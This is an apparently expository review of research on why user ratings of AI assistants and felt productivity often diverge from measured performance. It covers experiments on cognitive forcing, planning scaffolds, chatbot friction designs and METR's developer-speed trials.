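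Smallman and St. John argue that people trust their own eyesight too much. People take in only a small part of a scene at a time and miss many changes, but seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, so a realistic display seems to need no interpretation. The researchers tested two tools to help users catch up on missed changes. One replayed recent events at high speed, and the other listed the changes in a table.

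Many participants and some of the researchers' colleagues predicted that the replay would be useful. It was worse than no tool, because users missed new changes while they watched old ones. Users underestimated the table, which cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated missed changes. The article gives no sample sizes, so the precision of these figures is unclear, but a follow-up, *Naïve Realism* (2011), reports that numerous evaluations have found that more realism often impairs performance. Designers don't always have to choose between performance and preference, however. In Smallman and St. John's work, simplified, caricature-like icons did very well on both.

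### Ratings that come before the results

The Harvard students rated each class before they took the test, so they knew how the class had felt but not how much they had learned. In The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, Deslauriers describes students who come out of a star lecturer's class feeling that they have learned, and adds that "an hour later, they're not going to remember it". His experiment tested students immediately, so it doesn't measure that forgetting. Users can also rate an AI assistant before they see all its effects. If an assistant puts a mistake in a contract and the mistake causes trouble a year later, the user can't take that trouble into account when she rates the assistant today, even if she judges her experience so far correctly.

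Sauro and Lewis found that ratings given right after a task track performance better than ratings given at the end of a session. This seems to favour asking early, at least when users can see the result at once, such as whether the printer has accepted the paper. When the result appears later, researchers need to ask again, as *PersonaCUABench* did with its simulated users.

There is little evidence on how people's ratings change over time. Near the start of another physics course that used active learning, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk about why effort can help and why the feeling of learning can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students told Deslauriers and colleagues that their view of active learning had significantly improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. But the researchers report no comparison class without the talk, so they can't separate its effect from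 that of a semester's experience. A more direct test would have half the students rate a class before they see their scores and half afterwards.

### Favouring the interviewer's design

Participants in a product test often know or can guess which version the researcher made. They may assume it is the better one or want to please her. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this effect in 450 interviews with auto-rickshaw drivers and university students in Bangalore.

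In the first experiment, 200 men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said one phone used "my new player". Of the 200, 103 preferred the video on her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, so those with a preference favored her phone by about 2.5 to 1. When a foreign interviewer questioned drivers through a translator, the ratio was 5 to 1.

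The researchers then made one video visibly worse by halving its frame rate and keeping only about 1/28 of its pixels. Each row of the table shows the choices of 50 people.

| Participants and interviewer | Chose the poor video | Chose the good video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, neither video linked to the interviewer | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, poor video linked to the local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
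| Drivers, poor video linked to the foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, neither video linked to the interviewer | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, poor video linked to the foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

With the foreign interviewer, more drivers chose the poor video than the good one, 27 to 19. That difference could easily be chance, but the rise from 4 to 27 could not.

This may not be politeness. Participants often gave detailed reasons for their choice, and one student praised a video for its better frame rate although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues concluded that people seemed to believe what they said. Their comments can't settle the question, because a polite person will also give a reason when an interviewer asks for one. One participant asked the interviewer not to be cross if his answer was wrong. Whatever the motive, the effect probably matters more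 in a supervised test than when someone alone at home clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### New labels and AI labels

In Dell and colleagues' study, the interviewer described one video player as both new and her own, so novelty may explain part of the effect. It can't explain all of it, because the drivers chose the poor video more often when the interviewer was foreign.

In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested novelty separately. They gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically but were labelled "old" and "new" and differed in superficial features, such as colour or font. Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version. The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. It had a smaller effect on performance,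 though people missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. Expectations may therefore slightly improve people's performance with a tool as well as their opinion of it.

Calling a mouse AI-assisted had less effect in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary mouse under three descriptions: a plain mouse, one with predictive AI, and one with AI that responded to signals from a sensor, actually fake, under the other hand. On a seven-point scale, students' ratings of how well they expected to do averaged 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each AI version. Afterwards, the researchers found no reliable differences in workload, usability, speed or errors. The average usability score was lowest for the sensor version, at 73 compared with 83 for the plain mouse, but the difference wasn't significant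 in the test suited to the data. Yet in interviews, participants described the predictive AI mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and nobody suspected the deception.

The two experiments may disagree partly because Ma and colleagues asked people which version they preferred. That question can reveal a slight preference that separate questionnaires miss, especially with 28 people, a sample chosen to detect medium-sized effects. Earlier experiments with sham AI also conflict. In one, people rated their performance higher both before and after the task but did not actually improve, while in another, people reacted faster. Labels clearly raise expectations, but how much of that effect lasts once people have used the tool is uncertain.

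### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Random differences between users matter less as researchers average ratings from more people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of *σ* and *n* different people rate each of two tools, the standard error of the difference between the average ratings is *σ*√(2/*n*), so quadrupling the number of people halves it.

Effort, fluency and looks, by contrast, tend to push most users the same way, against the tool that demands more thought and towards the one that is smoother or more attractive. The interviewer's influence and the label also work mainly in one direction within a study, though researchers can reduce both by hiding who made each tool and swapping the labels. Users who rate tools early haven't yet seen the delayed faults, so their ratings favour whichever tool has more of them. These effects vary in strength from person to person,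 as they did between the drivers and the students in Bangalore, but they cancel out only if they also point in different directions.

When users give higher ratings to a smoother but less helpful assistant, collecting more ratings makes a company more certain of the wrong choice. Suppose assistant B would score 0.1 points higher than assistant A on a five-point scale if users rated only how much each one helped, but A's smoother manner adds 0.3 points to its ratings. A then leads by 0.2 points on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and 50 people rate each assistant, the random error in the difference between the average ratings is 0.2, and B still comes out ahead about 16% of the time. With 20,000 people rating each, the random error falls to 0.01 and A comes out ahead practically every time.

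### When users are right to dislike the effort

A low rating for a demanding tool can be fair. The difficulties Bjork describes are desirable only if they make people practice something they need to learn, and if those people know enough to have a chance of succeeding. The Harvard students practiced solving physics problems, which was what the test required. The discomfort of sitting through the stumbling lecture usually didn't help students learn more. They were wrong to think they had learned less, but it is reasonable to prefer the more pleasant of two equally effective lectures.

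Some researchers have suggested that making material harder to process, for instance with a hard-to-read font, encourages people to think more carefully. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that other studies dispute this. The paper also suggests that an easy-to-use system is likely to win physicians' support for continuing certification, because they will feel they are learning more. That may be good for participation, but for the reasons above, feeling that they are learning more isn't evidence that they are.

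Whether effort is worthwhile also depends on the user's goal. Someone who renews a parking permit once needs the permit and has little use for learning how the council's forms work. If an assistant makes her work out which form applies, it wastes her time, and she is right to give it a low rating. A low rating would also be right for the laborious trip-planning sessions in Imai and colleagues' data that produced no better plans than easy sessions did.

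Researchers can separate useful effort from wasted effort by removing the effort, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the outcome again. If people do just as well without the extra work, their complaints about it were justified. Deslauriers and colleagues came close to this design by keeping the handouts and solutions identical. The outcome measure has to suit the purpose, because a test on the same afternoon could miss a memory benefit that appears only a week later.

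## Assistants that make users think and are rated lower

The Harvard physics students learned more when they tried each problem before seeing the solution, but felt they had learned less. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found a similar pattern among people who wrote with an AI assistant. One group had to spell out their goals and plan the document before the assistant would draft it. This group produced slightly better documents than people who could ask for a draft straight away, but rated the assistant as less helpful.

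### Planning before the draft

The researchers recruited US workers online, and 297 of them completed two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3. One brief advised a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a client on how to introduce hybrid work. The order of the topics varied. The researchers offered a £20 bonus for each brief ranked in the top five, which gave people some reason to care about quality.

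Everyone worked in a chat window next to an editable document. For the first brief only, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use two extra panels, which they call a metacognitive scaffold because the panels help users think about their own goals and methods. When a user in this group typed a request, the first panel asked for her message, her reader, the effect she wanted on that reader, her main purpose and the level of detail. The assistant then used her answers to suggest, in a second panel, ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief and points to consider. She could edit these suggestions or ask for others before the assistant wrote a draft. The other 144 people could plan as much as they liked or just ask for a draft.

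Everyone used the plain version for the second brief, so the researchers could check whether any benefit remained without the panels. GPT-5.4, another AI model, scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, including the argument, the evidence and how feasible the proposal was. Users rated their workload from 1 to 10 on five of the six NASA-TLX scales.

| Average | First brief, with panels | First brief, without panels | Second brief, had panels earlier | Second brief, never had panels |
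|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| Time, in minutes | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 38.0% |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Helpfulness of the AI, out of 5 | 4.40 | 4.77 | not asked | not asked |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.78 | 4.09 | not asked | not asked |

The panels improved quality slightly, with an effect size of 0.29 on the first brief and 0.21 on the second. If scores follow a bell curve, the average brief written with the panels was better than about 61% of those written without them. The AI judge scored the four-day-week briefs 0.25 points higher than the hybrid-work briefs, so the topic made nearly three times as much difference as the panels did.

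After the researchers adjusted for how often people already used AI and how well they thought they wrote, the panels lowered the helpfulness rating by 0.34 points and the feeling of control by 0.25. The extra workload mostly went away once people stopped using the panels, but some of the habit seems to have stayed. On the second brief, people who had used the panels wrote prompts that stated the goal more clearly and broke the work into more definite parts, scoring 14.4 out of 39 on average, compared with 11.1 for the others.

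### How far to trust the result

An AI judge scored the briefs for quality. In the first round it gave higher scores to briefs with more headings, which panel users tended to write, so the researchers removed the formatting and had it score the briefs again. They also compared its scores with those of human raters, two for each of 107 briefs. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical scores.

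The human ratings show a much bigger benefit than the judge's scores. On those 107 briefs, the human raters put panel users ahead by 0.44 points on the first task and 0.43 on the second, while the judge put them ahead by only 0.07 each time, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Kewenig and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the judge didn't exaggerate the benefit, but the human raters saw the briefs with their headings and may have rewarded tidy presentation. Headings alone seem unlikely to explain the human raters' largest gap, which was 1.2 points on the first brief for feasibility, or whether the proposal included a realistic way of carrying it out. The panels probably improved the briefs, but by an uncertain amount.

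Panel users also spent about 70% longer on the first brief, so the extra time, rather than the panels, may have improved their work. When the researchers took time into account, the difference in quality stayed the same, and people who worked longer didn't write better briefs than others in their group. This makes time a less likely explanation, but people who take longer may be struggling, so these results don't show what users of the plain version would have written if they had spent another 11 minutes planning. No group got a fixed list of planning questions, so a printed list might have worked as well as the panels the assistant generated.

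The researchers did not preregister the study, which would have meant committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This matters because several results only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, a *p*-value below 0.05, and a slightly different analysis could have pushed any of them above it. The *p*-value was 0.037 for the quality of the second brief, and 0.026 and 0.046 for the two memory results. By chance, the group without panels also had a larger share of people with postgraduate degrees (36%, compared with 23%). This should have helped that group, if anything, so it doesn't explain why their briefs were weaker.

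The memory result is the least certain. Only 159 people completed the follow-up survey, about half the number the researchers had hoped to test. The two groups returned at almost the same rate, and an analysis that estimated the missing answers gave a similar result, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a very large one. The test was also easy, because people got credit for naming either of the two topics, even if they mixed up the order. The survey also asked them to write down what they remembered of each proposal, but the reported results cover only the topics, so they don't show whether someone who remembered writing about a four-day week also remembered her arguments for it.

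Nobody used both versions for the same kind of task and then chose between them, so the lower rating doesn't show that users preferred the plain version. Both groups were very satisfied. Users who had tried both might have noticed that the panels led to a better brief, or they might have minded the extra time even more.

### Whether users were wrong to rate it lower

Kewenig and colleagues argue that judging an assistant by how easy it feels can understate its value. However, they asked users how helpful they found the AI tool, and a user can fairly consider the time it took her when answering. The panels added about 11 minutes to her work and raised her brief's score by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. That gain is too small to justify the extra time on a routine memo, but it could be well worth it on a proposal that determines how a city's staff will work for years.

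Some of the benefit also came after panel users had rated the assistant. They rated it straight after the first brief, then wrote a second one that was slightly better and took no extra time. They spent about 39 minutes on the two briefs, and the other users spent about 27. If the better prompting habits lasted for ten more briefs, the extra 12 minutes would average about a minute per brief. But users wrote both briefs in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the habits lasted even until the next day.

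Users had other reasonable complaints. Some wanted more time to learn the panels, and others wanted to lock sentences they were happy with or make simple corrections throughout the document. The researchers didn't analyse these comments systematically, but the comments suggest that the panels had faults that made them awkward to use without improving the brief. An assistant can deserve a lower rating for such faults even if it improves the user's work.

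The experiment doesn't show whether panel users knew that their briefs were better. Kewenig and colleagues asked people how successful they had been, but report the answers only as part of the workload score. The same low rating could come from users who recognised the improvement but judged that it wasn't worth their time, or from users who mistakenly thought the panels had achieved nothing.

### Making people think before they accept advice

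While the panels change what users ask for, an older line of research studies which AI suggestions they accept. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong suggestion, and researchers once hoped that explanations would prevent it by showing people where the AI was wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where a step such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis makes someone think at the moment of decision.

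The 199 people in their analysis looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could decide when it would be wrong. Its suggestions were right for 75% of the meals. For the other 25%, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

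Each person used two designs. The plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one version added a note when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one made people decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise their answer, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one showed it only when they clicked a button. Some people also worked without AI.

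| Average | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions, out of 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

When the AI was wrong, people with forcing found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with plain explanations. They still did much worse than people who had no AI, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

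Across all the meals, the two AI groups did equally well, which suggests forcing also had a drawback. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with plain explanations. People who are quicker to reject bad advice may also reject some good advice. But the five-point difference is a rough inference from the totals and could be due to chance.

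The average ratings don't establish the trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues also report, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People trusted the forcing designs and wanted to use them slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. They did find them more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably from one another in ratings or results, so the data don't show that the most effective one was the least popular.

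The evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who trusted the system more, or were more eager to use it, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People who found the task harder tended to be better at spotting the right ingredient in those cases. Trusting users who accept whatever the AI suggests would produce this pattern with any design, including a plain one. The correlations therefore show that people who approved of the system more tended to miss more of the AI's mistakes, but not that forcing made people like the system less.

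The researchers split people at the midpoint of a questionnaire about how much they enjoy demanding thinking. Those who enjoy it more rated their wish to use the system significantly lower with forcing (3.44) than with plain explanations (3.75). Yet forcing raised their success when the AI was wrong from 8% to 29%. The others improved nearly as much, from 9% to 26%, and did not rate forcing lower. Dislike of mental effort can't easily explain this, because people who enjoy thinking should mind effort least. They may have disliked having to wait for a suggestion they would have checked anyway.

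### Prompts about the AI's plan

Many assistants now show a plan before they carry out a long task, so that users can correct it early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on such plans. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing or illogical step, and each error carried over into the draft.

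One group picked a step in the plan and chose or wrote down what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted people as overreliant if they accepted a plan or draft that contained an error.

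People who considered assumptions were overreliant least often, and people who considered what might fail were overreliant most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The evidence that the question about assumptions works better than the question about failure is therefore stronger than the evidence that either works better than no forcing question.

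A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result. People who considered assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with people who had no question to answer. This analysis also showed people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, although the simple averages show they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. Because the published analyses conflict, the benefit of the assumptions question needs confirmation.

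More effort made the review feel more useful without a matching gain in errors caught. People who did both exercises found them the most helpful, but they weren't significantly less overreliant than any other group. Ghosh and colleagues also write that users found the failures question more helpful than the assumptions question, but that difference wasn't significant. The assumptions question had the best results in the simple comparison and felt the least demanding, significantly less so than doing both exercises.

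People's opinions looked different when they could compare the designs. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions and the plain version. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the question about failures, and only one wanted neither question. The sample is small and people may have wanted to please the interviewer, but these answers suggest users don't always choose the design that demands the least. Several said the assumptions question gave them somewhere to start, which someone facing a six-step plan and a 500-word draft may appreciate.

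### Six kinds of friction

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six chatbot designs that add friction, along with an ordinary chatbot and writing without AI. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. After an interview and 50 simple sums meant to clear their short-term memory, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. They then tried to pick out one of their own sentences from among three alternatives, one of which was a paraphrase.

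| Design | What it demanded of users | Recall of own text | Recognition of own sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | Better | No clear change |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replies | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | Better | No clear change |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply again every 15 seconds | Better | No clear change |
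| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | Better | Better |
| Elenchus | Answer questions, because the chatbot gives no answers | Better | Better |

All six designs raised participants' workload and took longer to use than the ordinary chatbot, but they did not consistently improve memory. Only the two designs that never supplied a finished paragraph improved both kinds of memory. On a recall scale from 0 to 1, participants scored 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 with the chatbot that only asked questions.

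User Echo's failure is surprising because, like the most familiar kind of forcing, it makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Chen and Gero suggest that participants did think about their first draft, but the chatbot then returned a fairly complete text that they could adopt without much more thought. Initial effort may not be enough if the user can hand over the rest of the work. The designs also differed in other ways, so there are other possible explanations.

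Participants recalled even more of their text when they wrote without AI (0.88), and on average they finished faster than with any of the six designs. Writing without AI would therefore have been the better choice for someone who only needed to remember a short paragraph. The designs could still be worthwhile if they led to better writing, but Chen and Gero didn't assess the quality of the answers.

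All six designs made participants feel that the writing was more their own, by 1.0 to 2.25 points on a five-point scale, even as their frustration rose. Participants weren't asked for an overall rating, so it is unclear which feeling would have counted for more. A company that asked about only one of these feelings would get a good or bad result depending on which one it chose.

### When added effort pays

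How much people gain from checking advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Take the rates from the meal experiment at face value. Forcing raised success by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and following bad advice does *k* times as much harm as ignoring good advice. Forcing then pays, leaving aside the user's time, if

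19*ek* > 5(1 − *e*)

If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, forcing is slightly better even when both mistakes are equally harmful. If it is wrong 5% of the time, forcing is better only when following bad advice does more than five times as much harm as the other mistake. This is only an illustration, because the 5-point loss is uncertain and people would probably behave differently with a more accurate AI. But it shows why it could make sense to have someone pause before approving a drug dose but not before accepting a recipe.

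The effort also has to go into the task. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, the panels clearly made prompting the AI and keeping track of ideas more demanding, and people felt more rushed and annoyed. The effort of developing arguments rose less, and that increase was not statistically reliable. Part of the burden therefore seems to have come from operating the panels, and a simpler version might keep the better briefs while demanding less of users. One of Chen and Gero's participants similarly complained that the designs that kept hiding the reply left them working out how to deal with the "sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas.

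Users can also complete a step meant to make them think without thinking, which takes time and doesn't help them. When prompts had a minimum length, one participant typed long strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Among the people who wrote workplace briefs, 40% copied the task description into the chat for the second brief instead of writing their own instructions, despite the bonus for good work. Those who had used the panels were slightly less likely to do this (37%, compared with 44%).

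The right amount of effort also changes during a task. One participant who had already settled on an argument wanted facts to support it and found the chatbot's endless questions frustrating. The same questions can help someone who is still deciding what to argue. Many participants wanted to switch such features on and off. OpenAI added a similar option to ChatGPT in July 2025, a study mode that works through problems step by step.

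Letting users turn the thinking step on or off suits cases where they bear the consequences and can judge the benefit, such as when a user decides how much of her own essay she wants to remember. It works less well for catching mistakes, because a user who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to turn the step on. The case for making the step compulsory is stronger when a missed mistake would harm someone else, such as a patient who receives the wrong dose, provided tests show that the step catches more mistakes.

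## Preference, felt speed and measured speed in programming

In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge and the human raters disagreed about how much the planning panels had improved people's briefs. Code is easier to judge than a brief because a tester can run it to see whether it works. Coding tools can also record how long a task takes and which suggestions the programmer accepts. Researchers have therefore measured approval, time and correctness together more often in programming than in other work with AI.

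### Which suggestions programmers accept

In an early study, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people, mostly computer science students, solved short coding problems for 35 minutes. Each person used one of seven AI models or none. Three of the models suggested code as people typed, and the other four answered questions in a chat window. The models received the problem only if the programmer typed it in, to match ordinary work, where an assistant doesn't know what the programmer has in mind.

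The researchers measured productivity by how many problems people solved and how long each took. They counted a solution only if it passed hidden tests. They measured preference by the share of suggestions people accepted and the share of chat replies they copied code from. At the end, people rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per problem.

| Model | Change in time per problem | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
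|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

The table lists the models from weakest to strongest on standard coding benchmarks. People worked faster with the stronger models, but their preferences didn't follow the same order. CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per problem and CodeLlama-7b saved them no time, yet people accepted less of the larger model's code and rated it as less helpful. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance.

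The study compared too few models to show that preference and performance are generally unrelated. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the rankings by preference and performance differ only in the order of the two CodeLlama models, and the difference between those models' acceptance rates could be chance. The difference in speed is better established, at least in chat, where people were about 23% faster with the larger model. No model significantly increased the number of problems people solved. The study does give a plausible example of people preferring the less helpful of two models.

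People's comments suggest they liked CodeLlama-34b less because its suggestions often ignored the code they had already written and were sometimes in the wrong programming language. It also took about ten seconds to reply in chat, twice as long as the other two, although this delay didn't measurably slow people down.

Acceptance also reflects only a momentary decision. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. When the researchers checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b had survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. The share of accepted code that programmers kept therefore matched the time savings better than the acceptance rate did.

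Programmers can have good reason to value a suggestion that is wrong. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value of AI-Pair Programmers* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2023) reports a Microsoft study of 49 experienced programmers. The value they gave a suggestion was related to both its correctness and the effort involved, but more strongly to effort. The programmers saw considerable value in code that failed its tests. For example, a function that fails only on an empty list may need just one more line, provided the programmer notices the fault. Correctness was still a better guide than effort to which suggestions they valued most.

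How often developers accept AI suggestions may indicate how productive they feel more than how fast they work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in surveys, developers who accept more suggestions generally feel more productive and satisfied. Researchers have to time developers to find out whether they are also faster.

### The trial of early 2025

The best-known timing experiment comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

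The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. Because they had listed the tasks in advance, they couldn't seem more productive with AI just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

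The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted larger savings. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the study, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They also reported fairly accurately how long they had worked. On the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on their reported times and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

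The developers went wrong in comparing their speed with and without AI. A developer who has just finished a task with AI may know that it took two hours, but she can only imagine how long it would have taken without it, because nobody did the same task both ways. METR also asked for the overall estimate only once, at the end, and Sauro and Lewis had found that late ratings of ordinary software track performance less closely than early ones.

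Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's attempts, so much of that effort went into code they threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and starting again without it.

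Some developers may have mistaken an easier task for a faster one. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Developers might also have done more work on each task when they had AI, which would make the slowdown misleading. They wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the rest, which counts against this explanation.

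Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers or later tools. The projects in the study averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well enough to need little help. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

### Measurements since then

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the experiment's results. The table puts METR's measurements on the same scale as the self-reported figures, which include the median from a survey METR ran in early 2026.

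| Period and group | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 without | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, measured | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Early 2025, the same developers' own estimate | 80 | – |
| Late 2025, returning developers, measured | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Late 2025, new developers, measured | 96 | 85 to 109 |
| Early 2026, survey of technical workers, self-reported | 33 | – |

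Both estimates for late 2025 suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers a speedup likely and thinks the experiment probably understates it. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

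One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20. If she withholds the long task from the experiment, the experiment will show no speedup.

The time spent on a task has become harder to measure. Developers who use AI agents often work on something else while an agent is running, and some told METR that this made it hard to say how long each task had taken.

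The self-reported figure for 2026 comes from a survey in which METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was a threefold gain, but for value it was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because AI makes it worthwhile to do tasks that people would otherwise skip. If a task would take a developer 20 hours without AI but is worth only three hours of her time, she would never do it without AI. If she does it with AI in two hours, she gains the equivalent of one hour, though she may feel that she has saved 18.

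METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and these respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

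When METR asked survey respondents to look back to March 2025, their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial was running then, and the developers in it believed AI was making them about 1.25 times as fast when it was slowing them down. The survey respondents were different people and were estimating value rather than speed, so they may have been right, but the similarity between the two estimates is a reason to treat theirs with caution.

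The newest timing result comes from a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, so the study doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. But if a newer model can nearly halve the time, the slowdown with the much older models of early 2025 is a poor guide to current tools.

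Evidence from inside an AI company also points to faster work, though less directly. METR examined Anthropic's progress in building models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

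One large study found no clear gain from better models. In June 2026 a US government directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, measuring the share of proposed code changes that were merged within a week. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, a difference that could be chance. Five ordinary model upgrades didn't raise the share.

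The share of changes that developers merged had little room to rise, because it was already above 90%. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged their own changes in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore mainly shows that the developer was satisfied, so it is closer to user approval than to an independent measure of outcomes. The number of changes merged per week has no such ceiling, and it rose by 2.4% after the upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. But a developer who finishes the same changes in half the time can spend the rest of the week on something else, so this result doesn't rule out large time savings.

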